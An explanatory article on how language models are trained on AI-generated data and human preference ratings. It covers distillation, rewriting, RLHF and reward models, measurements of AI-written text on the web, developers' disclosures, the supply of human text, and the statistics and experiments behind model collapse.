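# Training AI models on AI-generated data, and what human preference ratings add

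## What is AI-generated training data, and where do human ratings come in?

AI-generated training data is text, images or other material that an AI model produces and developers use to train that model or another one. Researchers usually call it synthetic data. Natural data is material that people produced or recorded from the world without a generative model. Early language models learned almost entirely from natural data such as web pages, code and academic papers, but current ones use more synthetic data. In a document about Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model from 2026, the developer Anthropic lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training materials. It also mentions paid workers who help improve the models through "preference selection", which means choosing the best of several outputs.

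AI-generated data and human ratings are parts of one process. A model writes text, people or programs pick the better results, and a later model learns from those results. To understand what this process can and cannot do, readers need to know what a language model is and how developers train it.

### Tokens, loss and the two stages of training

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris" and spreads the rest over thousands of other tokens. To generate text, a computer draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. The probability of a passage is the product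 of the probabilities of its tokens, so a language model defines a probability distribution over all possible texts. Its output is a sample from that distribution.

Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, so that the model gives real text a higher probability. Success is measured by the loss, and lower is better. At each point in a training passage, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, 1/8 gives 3 bits and 1/1,000 gives about 10. Because models split text into tokens differently, researchers often divide the total loss by the length of the text in bytes and compare models fairly in bits per byte.

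The loss cannot fall to zero, because text is never fully predictable. Nathan Lambert gives the exact relation in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Let q be the distribution that the training text comes from and p the model's distribution. Then

average loss = H(q) + D(q‖p)

H(q) is the entropy of the source, meaning how unpredictable its text is even to someone who knows the source perfectly. D(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model is from the source, and it is zero only when the two match. Training can reduce only D(q‖p), so it moves a language model towards whatever wrote its training text, whether that was people or another model. If it was another model, the target includes that model's mistakes and gaps.

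Developers train language models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token over a large and varied body of text. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues any text it receives but does not reliably follow instructions. For example, it may respond to a question with more questions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict good answers to sample requests. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model generates answers, each answer receives a score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers now use synthetic data in both pretraining and post-training.

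### Four routes from output to training data

Some AI-generated text enters training data by accident, which is called contamination. Developers use automatic crawlers to collect web pages in bulk, and models wrote some of the text on those pages. DeepSeek built the training set for V3's base model from web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data. But DeepSeek-AI (2025) acknowledged in *DeepSeek-R1* that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have acquired knowledge from those models indirectly.

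In rewriting, developers deliberately create training data by instructing a model to restate a natural document in another form. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, used educational web pages that a small model, SmolLM2-1.7B, had rewritten as lists of frequently asked questions, tables, tutorials or mathematical expositions. Much of the content comes from the original page, while the wording and arrangement come from the rewriter, which may also add things it learned elsewhere. By the usual approximations, training a model with N parameters takes about 6N arithmetic operations per token. For a rewriter of the same size, reading a page and writing a version of equal length takes about 4N operations per token of output, so rewriting a document takes about two-thirds as much computation as training on the result.

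In distillation, one model (the student) learns from the outputs of another (the teacher), which is usually larger or more capable. Originally, the student learned to match the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next token, so it also learned which other tokens were nearly as likely. Today the word often means only that the student trains on text the teacher generated. For example, DeepSeek trained several smaller models on the outputs of R1, a model that works through mathematics and programming problems at length before it answers. The smaller models are cheaper to run, and DeepSeek reports that they reason better than the ordinary assistant versions of the same models.

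The last route needs no teacher model. A model attempts a task many times, the developers keep the good attempts, and the next version trains on those. During R1's development, DeepSeek gave an intermediate version a large set of reasoning problems, sampled several solutions to each and kept only the correct ones, which left about 600,000 training examples. Many solutions could be checked by a verifier, an automatic test such as comparing a final number with the known answer. For other problems, DeepSeek used V3 to compare the attempt with a reference solution. The developers also selected for style, removing solutions that mixed languages or ran to long, unreadable paragraphs.

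Distillation is intentional, unlike contamination, but outsiders can rarely tell which has happened. In January 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs of OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek told the referees of its paper that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, though R1's base model would have been trained on any AI-written text already on the web. DeepSeek did not publish the training data with the paper, so readers could not check this account.

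Developers also combine the routes, often with human help. To give R1 a more readable style, DeepSeek first had human annotators rewrite some of an earlier model's reasoning as natural conversation. A language model then produced many more examples in the same style, and people checked them. It is hard to say whether a person or a machine wrote the resulting text.

### What a preference rating is

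Software can easily check whether a sum is correct, but most of what people ask of an assistant is harder to check automatically. For these requests, developers use preference ratings, in which people judge one output to be better than another.

Lambert's *Preference Data* shows how a model can produce a better and a worse answer without a human rater. In its example, a user asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. One answer opens with "Golden swimmer, circling slow". The other opens with "In circles bright, the goldfish glides", which breaks the rule with its first word. A model wrote the first poem with the rule in its instructions and the second without it, so the better answer was known in advance. Without such a rule, no program can settle which poem is nicer, so someone has to read them.

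Developers ask raters to compare answers rather than write better ones because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than producing a good one. However, a rating only shows which answer the rater preferred, and both may contain errors. Companies collect these judgements from paid workers and from users. The image generator Midjourney, for example, shows several pictures for each request and counts the one the user selects as preferred. Many interfaces let raters mark how strongly they favour one side, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly keep only the record of which side won.

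### From ratings to a reward model

A pile of separate verdicts is awkward to train on. Developers want a number for any answer, including answers that nobody has rated. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 that *Lecture 8*, on the website of Lambert's textbook, calls "the backbone of reward modeling". It supposes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that a rater's choices reflect the scores with some noise:

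P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If answer A has a score of 1 and answer B a score of 0, the probability that a rater prefers A is 2.718 / (2.718 + 1), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so scores of 101 and 100 also give 73%.

The formula makes a strong assumption. If A scores 1 point higher than B and B scores 1 point higher than C, then A must score 2 points higher than C, and raters must prefer A to C 88% of the time. But real preferences shift with context, and on complicated matters people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can represent. Developers still use the formula because it works well enough in practice.

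A reward model is a program that estimates these scores. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* describes the standard recipe. Developers take a language model and add a small final layer that outputs a single number instead of next-token probabilities. They then train it on pairs of answers that people have already compared. For each pair, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice. If the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen answer 1 point below, the loss is 1.31, and the correction to the scores is nearly three times as large. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores come to predict which answers people will favour.

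Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, puts the reward model to work. Its basic procedure starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning:

1. The model generates several answers to each of many requests, and people compare them.
2. Developers fit a reward model to the comparisons.
3. The language model answers new requests, the reward model scores each answer, and the training algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well.

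The last step repeats many thousands of times with no person involved. This is efficient but risky, because the reward model is only an estimate and some bad answers will score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward when the model drifts from its starting point, so that it changes only where the gain in reward exceeds the penalty. The penalty is a constant, β, times the natural logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become. With β at 0.1, an answer that is now ten times as probable as before loses 0.23 points.

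OpenAI used this procedure to turn its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers and rank the model's outputs. The contractors preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

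RLHF therefore also trains a model on its own output. In the comparison step, raters only choose between outputs the model has written. Some developers now have another model choose instead of human raters, a practice known as AI feedback.

### Where could anything new come from?

A model's output depends on its training data, the request it receives and the random draws that pick each token. The random draws contain no knowledge of the world, so a successor trained on this output seems unable to learn anything that was not already in the original data. The loss formula also suggests this limit, because the best possible fit to the first model's text is a copy of that model. In practice the copy may be worse, because any finite sample leaves out many rare cases. Repeated over several rounds, these omissions can lead to model collapse, in which accuracy or diversity declines from one model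 to the next.

But training on model output often helps. Roberts and colleagues trained a model only on a fixed collection of 5 billion tokens of web text. That model then rewrote the documents it had learned from, and the researchers trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of originals and rewrites. At every size they tried, up to 3 billion parameters, the new model predicted held-out text better than the best model trained on the originals alone.

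Human ratings raise a similar difficulty. A rater who picks the golden swimmer poem writes no new text, and the model could already write both poems. The choice, unlike the text, comes from outside the model, but it is very small compared with trillions of tokens. What can a successor learn from text that its predecessor derived from data they have both seen? And what does a person's choice among such texts add?

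## How much training data is written by AI, and how much will be?

These questions matter more if models already learn from a lot of AI-written text. Researchers can sample the web to estimate how much of it enters training data unintentionally, but outsiders depend on developers to disclose how much they generate on purpose.

### AI-written text on the web

Many developers train on Common Crawl, a free public archive of billions of web pages, so it is a useful guide to how much AI writing ends up in training data. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, sampled about 490,000 English-language pages from the archive's snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. A detection program called Open Pangram checked each page for wording that models use more often than people do. The program found significant signs of AI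 writing or editing on 10% of a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026.

That sample includes many pages that people wrote before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Among pages published since then, over one-third show signs of AI authorship.

Most of the growth is on commercial sites. In samples from 2026, the program flagged 9.4% of .com pages and 4.6% of .org pages, but 1.0% of .edu pages and 0.8% of .gov pages. In early 2022, all four rates were between 0.4% and 1.1%. Few people were publishing chatbot text then, so most of those detections were probably false alarms. University and government pages have therefore barely changed, although the .gov sample is small, with five of 669 pages flagged.

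Bestvater and colleagues also counted words and punctuation directly, which requires no AI detector. On pages published after ChatGPT's release, em dashes are now about twice as frequent as in 2023, and the construction "it's not just X, it's Y" is nearly three times as frequent. People may have picked up some of these habits from chatbots, so the counts cannot be used to estimate the share of text written by AI, but they support the finding that it is rising.

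Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, looked only at new material. They took pages from the Internet Archive, a library of saved websites, and dated each by its first capture. Their sample covers 33 monthly intervals between August 2022 and May 2025. They kept the longest paragraph from each English page, provided it had at least 100 words, and ran it through another Pangram detector. By mid-2025 the detector classified roughly 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

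The highest figure comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by the marketing agency Graphite. Graphite randomly selected 55,400 articles from Common Crawl, published from January 2020 to March 2026, and averaged the results of three detectors. A year after ChatGPT's release, 35.9% of new articles were primarily AI-generated. The share reached 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and then levelled off, with 50.9% at the end of 2025 and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026. In a separate study, Graphite found that such articles seldom appear in Google or ChatGPT, and it suspects that this is why publishers stopped increasing their number.

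| Source | Material | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages in a crawl, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages in that crawl published since ChatGPT | over one-third |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived websites, mid-2025 | about 35% |
| Graphite | New articles, first quarter of 2026 | 50% |

These results are compatible because the 10% figure covers everything a crawler finds at one time, whatever its age, while the other figures cover only what people and companies have added recently. The two Pew figures also suggest that a little under 30% of the crawl is newer than ChatGPT. This is a rough estimate, which assumes that nearly all the AI text is recent and that pages with known dates resemble the rest.

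Graphite's flow is higher than the others mainly because it counts only articles and listicles, which companies produce in bulk to attract visitors from search engines and which models write cheaply. It leaves out shop pages, forum threads and the front pages of institutions. Its threshold for AI text is stricter than the other two, though. AI generally has to account for most of an article, while Pew and Dolezal's team also count substantial editing or assistance.

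The AI-written share of all pages can grow even when the share among new pages is steady, as long as new pages contain more AI text than old ones. The share of .com pages flagged as AI-written rose from 5.5% in early 2025 to 9.4% in 2026, while the share Graphite found among new articles hardly changed. The agreement between the studies is less reassuring because they all use Pangram's detectors, so any errors in those detectors would affect them all. Only Graphite also uses detectors from other companies.

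Dolezal and colleagues also compared pages flagged as AI-written with other pages. The flagged pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning, and their average score for positive sentiment was about twice as high. Months with more AI text did not have significantly more false statements or a more uniform writing style, but with so few months to compare, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect. The similarity result matters to developers because a billion tokens of new web text are probably less varied in content than a billion tokens from before ChatGPT.

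These percentages don't measure the share of AI text in a training set, because they count pages or articles rather than tokens, and because developers filter a crawl heavily before using it. A training set will contain less AI text than Pew's 10% suggests if its developer favours educational and official pages, and more if the developer wants the newest material.

### What developers generate on purpose

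Some developers now generate far more AI text than they are likely to pick up by accident. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Arcee trained a model with 400 billion parameters. Its data supplier, DatologyAI, generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text. About 6.5 trillion were rewritten web documents, 1 trillion were similar text in languages other than English, and 0.8 trillion were code. The full mix contained 20 trillion tokens, and Arcee trained the model on 17 trillion of them.

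Sirovatka and colleagues do not state what share of the mix was synthetic. If all 8 trillion synthetic tokens were used once, the share was about 40%. If the other 12 trillion tokens contained AI text at Pew's rate of 10%, they would add about 1.2 trillion tokens of unintended AI text, about one-seventh of the amount DatologyAI generated deliberately. This comparison is rough because code and older documents differ from a 2026 web crawl.

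Most of Trinity's synthetic text is rewritten, so a single percentage for "AI-written" data would count text whose facts come from people together with text that a model invented.

The Russian company Yandex separates the two in Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). It pretrained this model on 17.5 trillion tokens and divides the corpus into three categories:

- Natural data includes web pages, source code, books, scientific papers, legal codes and medical textbooks.
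- Semi-synthetic data includes rewritten web pages, and solutions that a model generated or corrected for existing problems.
- Fully synthetic data consists of tasks and solutions that models generated from scratch.

One of Yandex's semi-synthetic examples starts with two sentences on the founding of Saint Petersburg. In the rewritten version, a guide on a riverboat tells tourists the same facts. The rewrite keeps the date and the founder from the source and adds the boat and the guide.

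Yandex's use of such text has grown. Yandex built an earlier model by training Alibaba's Qwen3 further, and rewritten and other augmented text initially made up about 5–10% of the tokens in that extra training. For the new model, Yandex generated augmented versions of about 30% of its factual web documents and stopped there because of the cost. That 30% is a share of documents in one part of the corpus, so it does not mean that models wrote 30% of the training data.

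Smaller developers also use a lot of synthetic text. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter coding model from the software company JetBrains, pretrained on 10.6 trillion tokens. The web data includes large synthetic collections derived from Common Crawl, rewritten Wikipedia pages and generated encyclopedia articles. The code data includes generated explanations, reviews and translations between programming languages. NVIDIA also pretrained its Nemotron 3.5 Lightning model on a mix of crawled and synthetic material.

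Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), by contrast, reports pretraining a model on 30 trillion tokens of human-generated text. The developers used no text from language models at this stage and tried to remove AI-written material from the sources they collected. They argue that abilities learned by imitating another model are harder to steer and improve. The finished model was competitive with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 across a wide range of tests, so a model can be strong without synthetic pretraining data, though this does not prove that leaving it out helped.

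Even MAI-Thinking-1 was trained on AI-written text in post-training. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) says that models wrote all the answers used in supervised fine-tuning, although it also mentions human-written responses to which models added reasoning. Microsoft generated this data with internal versions of its models. Some of the requests used in fine-tuning and in reinforcement learning with a reward model came from users' conversations with its Copilot assistant. In post-training, people contributed mostly questions and judgements.

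### What the leading laboratories do not disclose

The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content. The standard form has three size ranges for text, and the highest is "more than 10 trillion tokens". Developers also report on the form whether they used synthetic data and which models produced it, but there is no field for how much they used.

OpenAI selects the highest range in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and confirms that it used synthetic text, images, audio and video. It names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that generated this data, so one of the world's most capable models was trained partly on its predecessors' output. OpenAI also used specialised internal and third-party models to fill gaps in particular subjects, languages and formats. The natural data included Common Crawl and pages that OpenAI's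 own crawler collected as late as May 2026, when AI-written pages were already common.

A Californian law requires even less. According to the text on Counsel Stack, developers must disclose whether they use synthetic data generation and may explain why, but they need not say how much synthetic data they use. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* confirms that the company uses synthetic data. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects other developers to base their disclosures on those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

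OpenAI's summaries don't say what fraction of its training tokens were generated by models, and neither does Anthropic's brief mention of "synthetic data generated by other models". Outsiders also cannot tell how much of that text restates human documents, how the developers divide it between pretraining and post-training, or how much more AI text comes in through web crawls. OpenAI's training data could total 11 trillion tokens or 100 trillion, so outsiders couldn't calculate the percentage even if they knew the amount of synthetic text.

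Other developers' summaries are little better. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), AIAL looked for every summary that EU law required by August 2026. It found 39 and judged that 20 more were missing. The summaries were often ambiguous about synthetic data, even though the form has specific fields for it. Most developers also named Common Crawl without identifying the snapshot. The snapshot matters because Pew's detector flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021 and more than 9% in 2026.

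Among Chinese developers, AIAL found a summary only from MiniMax. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* quotes Alibaba's statement that the Qwen3 models trained on 36 trillion tokens, including synthetic data, but the quoted passage doesn't give the synthetic share either.

### Is human text running out?

Developers turned to synthetic data partly because they expected a shortage of human text. In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI published *Will we run out of data?*, which compared the growth of training sets with the amount of text people had written. They forecast that developers would use up high-quality text, such as books and scientific papers, before 2026, and lower-quality text sometime between 2030 and 2050.

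The team revised the forecast in 2024 to account for two findings: carefully filtered web pages work about as well as hand-picked sources, and models can benefit from training on the same text several times. The researchers now estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If training sets kept growing at the same rate, they would match this stock in size between 2026 and 2032. In a September 2025 report on AI in 2030, Epoch AI expected human text to last until about 2027 and synthetic data to help fill the gap afterwards.

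Published training sets are still well below the central estimate. Microsoft's 30 trillion tokens are a tenth of it, and Qwen3's 36 trillion, some of them synthetic, are 12%. The largest closed models may have used much more. The 2022 forecast for high-quality text was too pessimistic, at least about the practical effect on pretraining, because in 2026 Microsoft could still pretrain a competitive model on human-generated text alone and needed synthetic data only in post-training.

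Yandex's experience suggests that developers also miss much of the human text that exists. Its researchers used a search engine to find useful pages for a set of factual questions, then checked whether those pages were in the training corpus. Only 35% were. Filters had removed another 24%, and Yandex had never collected the remaining 41%. In response, Yandex doubled its raw corpus and improved its filters. The company runs a search engine, so it can collect pages more easily than most developers, but the result shows that a training set can lack useful text that is available on the web.

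Developers mostly report shortages of particular kinds of text. Kojic and colleagues had so little high-quality code that they trained on their raw code collection three times. Yandex wanted its model to handle up to 256,000 tokens at once but found few natural documents that long, so it generated long examples. Microsoft used synthetic data where human examples were scarce or where training needed many problems with checkable answers. Such needs would remain even if the web still contained hundreds of trillions of unused tokens, because few people write out every step of their reasoning or record how they used software.

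Most of this data is still based on human text. In Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the Berkeley professor Dan Klein attributes the intelligence of current models to information that people put on the web without using such models. Rewriting existing documents extends that supply but doesn't remove the need for source documents.

### How far could the AI share rise?

A simple calculation shows how quickly AI text can accumulate on the web. Suppose an archive starts with 100 units of human text and gains 15 units every year, and that models write half of each year's additions. After t years,

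AI share = 7.5t / (100 + 15t)

The AI-written share of the archive is 6.5% after one year, 21% after five years, 30% after ten and 37.5% after twenty. It can never exceed half, because the old text is all human-written and so is half of the new text. More generally, the archive's AI share moves towards that of the text being added, and it moves more slowly when the archive is larger.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and Pew's results suggest a slower rise. Those results roughly fit an archive that gains 11 units a year, about 35% of them AI-written. The AI-written share of such an archive would be 10% in July 2026, about three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, and about 18% in late 2032. The estimate may be low, because 35% is an average since 2022 and models probably write a larger share of new pages now than in 2023.

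Such projections assume, among other things, that the archive grows by the same amount each year and that old pages survive. If the archive instead grows by 15% a year, with AI still writing half of the additions, the AI share after ten years is 38% instead of 30%, though it still can't exceed half. Websites also disappear, and the AI share rises faster when old human-written pages vanish from a crawl.

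The most important assumption is that models keep writing the same fraction of new text. Suppose instead that people continue to add 7.5 units a year, but AI output starts at 7.5 units and doubles annually. After five years, models would have written 63% of the archive, including 94% of the text added in the fifth year. Graphite's plateau is evidence against such growth for articles, but the plateau has lasted only about five quarters, and a change in search engines or in the cost of writing could end it.

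A 2022 report from the European police agency Europol estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). In 2026, AI-generated text accounts for about 10% of English pages in Pew's crawl and half of the new articles in Graphite's sample. The comparison is imperfect because "online content" includes more than text. But to reach 90% of the whole web within four years, AI output would have had to exceed everything already online several times over. Early growth made that seem possible, as the AI share of new articles rose from almost nothing to 36% in a year. The share then took more than another year to reach half, and stayed there.

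Developers choose what goes into a training set, so no such ceiling applies to it. They can discard recent web pages, repeat older human-written ones or generate several versions of each document. Arcee and Microsoft trained comparably ambitious models in the same period, but Arcee used trillions of tokens of synthetic pretraining text and Microsoft used none. The future share of AI-written training data will therefore depend more on whether developers find that it improves their models than on how many AI-written articles appear online.

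## Why do models degrade when trained on earlier models' output?

The best-known reason AI-written data might not improve a model is repeated training on model output. A developer might train a model on human text, sample new text from it, train a second model on that sample alone, and keep going. Researchers call this a self-consuming loop, and each round of training and sampling is a generation. An error that would hardly matter in one model can grow over many generations because no new human text enters the loop to correct it.

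Suppose a word makes up one in 10,000 words of human text, and each generation's training set contains 10,000 words. On average the word appears once per set, but there is a 37% chance that it doesn't appear at all. A model that counts words will give a missing word a probability of zero, and no later model in the loop can recover it. If the word appears twice, the next model will generate it twice as often as people do.

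### Three sources of error

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trace model collapse to three kinds of error.

The main error comes from finite samples, as with the missing word. It would vanish if every generation had unlimited data, but otherwise the errors add up like the steps of a random walk. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) works through a simple case in which each model estimates only the mean of a bell curve whose standard deviation is known to be 1. With 100 samples, the first estimate typically misses by about 0.1. The next sample is scattered around that wrong value, so the second estimate adds a new error to the old one. After k generations, the expected squared error is k/100. After 100 generations, the typical error is about 1, as large as the standard deviation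 of the original data.

Models also introduce errors when they can't represent the shape of the real data. Suppose the data form two equal clusters, centred on −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the model can only produce a single bell curve. Even with unlimited data, the best fit has its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of about 3.2, so the model often generates values near 0, where there is almost no real data. On its own, this error occurs only once, because a second bell curve can fit the first one's output perfectly. But later models can't recover the two clusters from that output, and sampling errors accumulate on top of the original error.

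Finally, the training algorithm or the loss may favour some solutions over others, even when the model could represent the data exactly and has plenty of it. If this bias is in the same direction in every generation, it compounds. For example, if each model gave rare phrases 10% less probability than they had in its training data, then after ten generations they would appear only 35% as often as in human text.

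These errors interact. A more flexible model can fit the original distribution better, but it can also fit random quirks in its training sample, which the next generation then learns as if they were real patterns.

### A shrinking bell curve

The bell curve, or normal distribution, makes it possible to calculate how fast variety disappears. Start with a curve of variance σ², where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. In each generation, draw n samples, fit a new curve to them, and draw the next n samples from the new curve. The usual way to fit it is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes the sample most probable. Minimising a language model's loss follows the same principle. For a bell curve, maximum likelihood gives

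new variance = (1/n) × the sum of (x − m)² over the n samples

where m is the sample's own mean. This estimate is slightly too small on average, because the samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. Its expected value is (1 − 1/n) times the variance of the curve that produced the sample. After k generations,

expected variance = (1 − 1/n)^k × σ²

With n = 100, the expected variance falls by 1% each generation. About 90% remains after ten generations, 37% after 100 and less than 1% after 500. Most runs keep less variance than this, because the average is raised by a few runs in which the variance happens to grow. In the median run, only about 13% remains after 100 generations.

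Statisticians often correct the bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance constant. Shumailov and colleagues proved that even with this correction, the variance falls to zero in the long run, with probability 1. The correction makes the random factor by which the variance changes each generation average exactly 1. But a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the starting value, so chance fluctuations still push a typical run downwards. With n = 100, the median run keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 generations, compared with 13% without the correction. This fits the finding in *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) that biased estimates speed up the loss of diversity and that removing the bias slows it.

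The average across runs can even move in the opposite direction from a typical run. Xu and colleagues studied the case where the mean is known and only the variance has to be estimated. The probability that the variance is close to zero approaches 1, yet the average squared error of the estimate grows without limit, in proportion to (1 + 2/n)^k − 1, because the variance becomes extremely large in rare runs. Researchers who measure diversity in a typical run will therefore describe collapse differently from those who measure average error, which is one source of the dispute over how much collapse matters in practice.

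Larger samples slow the process. With n = 10,000, the expected variance after 100 generations is still 99% of the original. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved an upper limit on how long the variance can be expected to last, and this limit grows roughly in proportion to n. They conclude that collapse takes a long time in such simple models when the samples are large.

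### Why rare cases go first

In the bell curve, a small loss of variance makes extreme values, which researchers call the tails of the distribution, much rarer. After ten generations with n = 100, if the variance has fallen to its expected 90% and the centre hasn't moved, values more than one original standard deviation from the centre are about 8% rarer than at the start, and values more than three away are 40% rarer. After 100 generations, with 37% of the variance left, values more than three original standard deviations away have gone from one in 370 to about one in 1.4 million.

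Words follow a similar pattern. Suresh and colleagues analysed a loop in which each model only records how often every word occurs, and then generates a new text of the same length. If a word occurs c times in the original text, the probability that it survives k generations is at least 1 − e^(−c/k). Their more exact formula gives these approximate chances of survival:

| Occurrences in the original text | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
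|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 86% |

A word that is ten times as common lasts roughly ten times as long. The average frequency of a word over many runs does not change. But a rare word disappears in most runs and becomes much more common in a few, so each run ends up with a smaller vocabulary in which some words are over-represented. If the loop continues long enough, only one word is left. Each word's chance of being the one left equals its frequency in the original text.

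Neural language models lose words less abruptly because they give every token at least a tiny probability, so a lost word can in principle come back. But once a word is missing from the training data, the next model can't learn from that data how often or in what contexts people use it.

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish two stages. In early collapse, the model loses information about the tails of the data distribution, where the rare cases are. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has far less variety. Early collapse is easy to miss because average test scores depend mostly on common cases. Shumailov and colleagues warn that it can do harm, since rare events in the data often concern marginalised groups.

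### The first experiments

To test these ideas on a language model, Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rather than training it from scratch. They then had the model write a 64-token continuation for every 64-token block of the training text, which produced a synthetic dataset the same size as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and continued the process for nine generations. They repeated the whole experiment five times.

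The results are given in perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average loss in bits per token. A model with a perplexity of 34 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens at each step. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered OPT-125m's perplexity on wikitext2 from 115 to 34. When later generations trained only on synthetic text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. These models were clearly worse than the model trained on the real articles, but they kept most of the improvement from fine-tuning.

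In another version, Shumailov and colleagues mixed a random 10% of the original data into each generation's training set. They describe the damage as minor, and perplexity in their chart is about 42 or below. However, these models also went through their training data ten times rather than five, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the human text.

Later models produced more passages that the first model considered highly probable, as one would expect if the tails of the distribution were shrinking. They also produced some passages that the first model would almost never have written. Given one prompt about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled passage on Revival architecture, and the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. To check whether repetition was causing the decline, the researchers penalised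 repeated phrases. This made the decline worse, and perplexity doubled compared with the original.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of sampling error, because the researchers generated text with beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and looks for the most probable one. Beam search favours common phrasing even when the model has learned the rare cases correctly, so it may have caused part of the narrowing.

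Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, ran similar loops with images and trained every model from scratch. MAD stands for "Model Autophagy Disorder", named after mad cow disease, which spread through cattle that ate other cattle's remains. One series of models, built with the image generator StyleGAN2, started from 70,000 photographs of faces. Another used a diffusion model, which generates an image by gradually removing noise, and started from 60,000 handwritten digits. Each later generation trained on the same number of synthetic images.

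Alemohammad and colleagues measured quality by how many generated images resembled real ones, and diversity by how much of the variety in the real images the model could still produce. Both fell within five generations. By the tenth generation, the generated digits were illegible. A faint cross-hatched pattern in the first model's faces grew more visible with each generation because every new model added the same flaw to images that already had it. The pattern is probably a product of StyleGAN2's design, in which case more samples would not have removed it.

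When the researchers generated only more typical images, the images kept their quality but diversity fell faster. Having people select attractive outputs can have a similar effect.

Alemohammad and colleagues also tried keeping all 70,000 original photographs in every training set, which slowed the decline in the face models but did not stop it. The synthetic images accumulated, so by the sixth generation the photographs made up only one-sixth of the training set. Whether accumulating data this way prevents collapse is now central to the debate about realistic conditions.

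New real images worked better. In the experiment with digits, the researchers gave each generation 2,000 new real images along with 2,000 synthetic ones. The models' accuracy settled at a stable level that did not depend on how good the first model was. In simulations with bell curves, a modest amount of synthetic data improved the result because it carried information from real samples that earlier generations had trained on, but too much made the result worse. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) notes that a verifier that selects the synthetic data can also prevent the decline. Like new real images, the verifier brings in information from outside the loop.

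### How error grows when each generation replaces the last

Experiments with neural networks can't easily separate one source of error from another. *Model Collapse Demystified* (Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe, 2024) therefore analyses linear regression, where the error can be derived exactly. A linear regression model predicts a number by multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results. The true weights are fixed, and the model estimates them from noisy examples.

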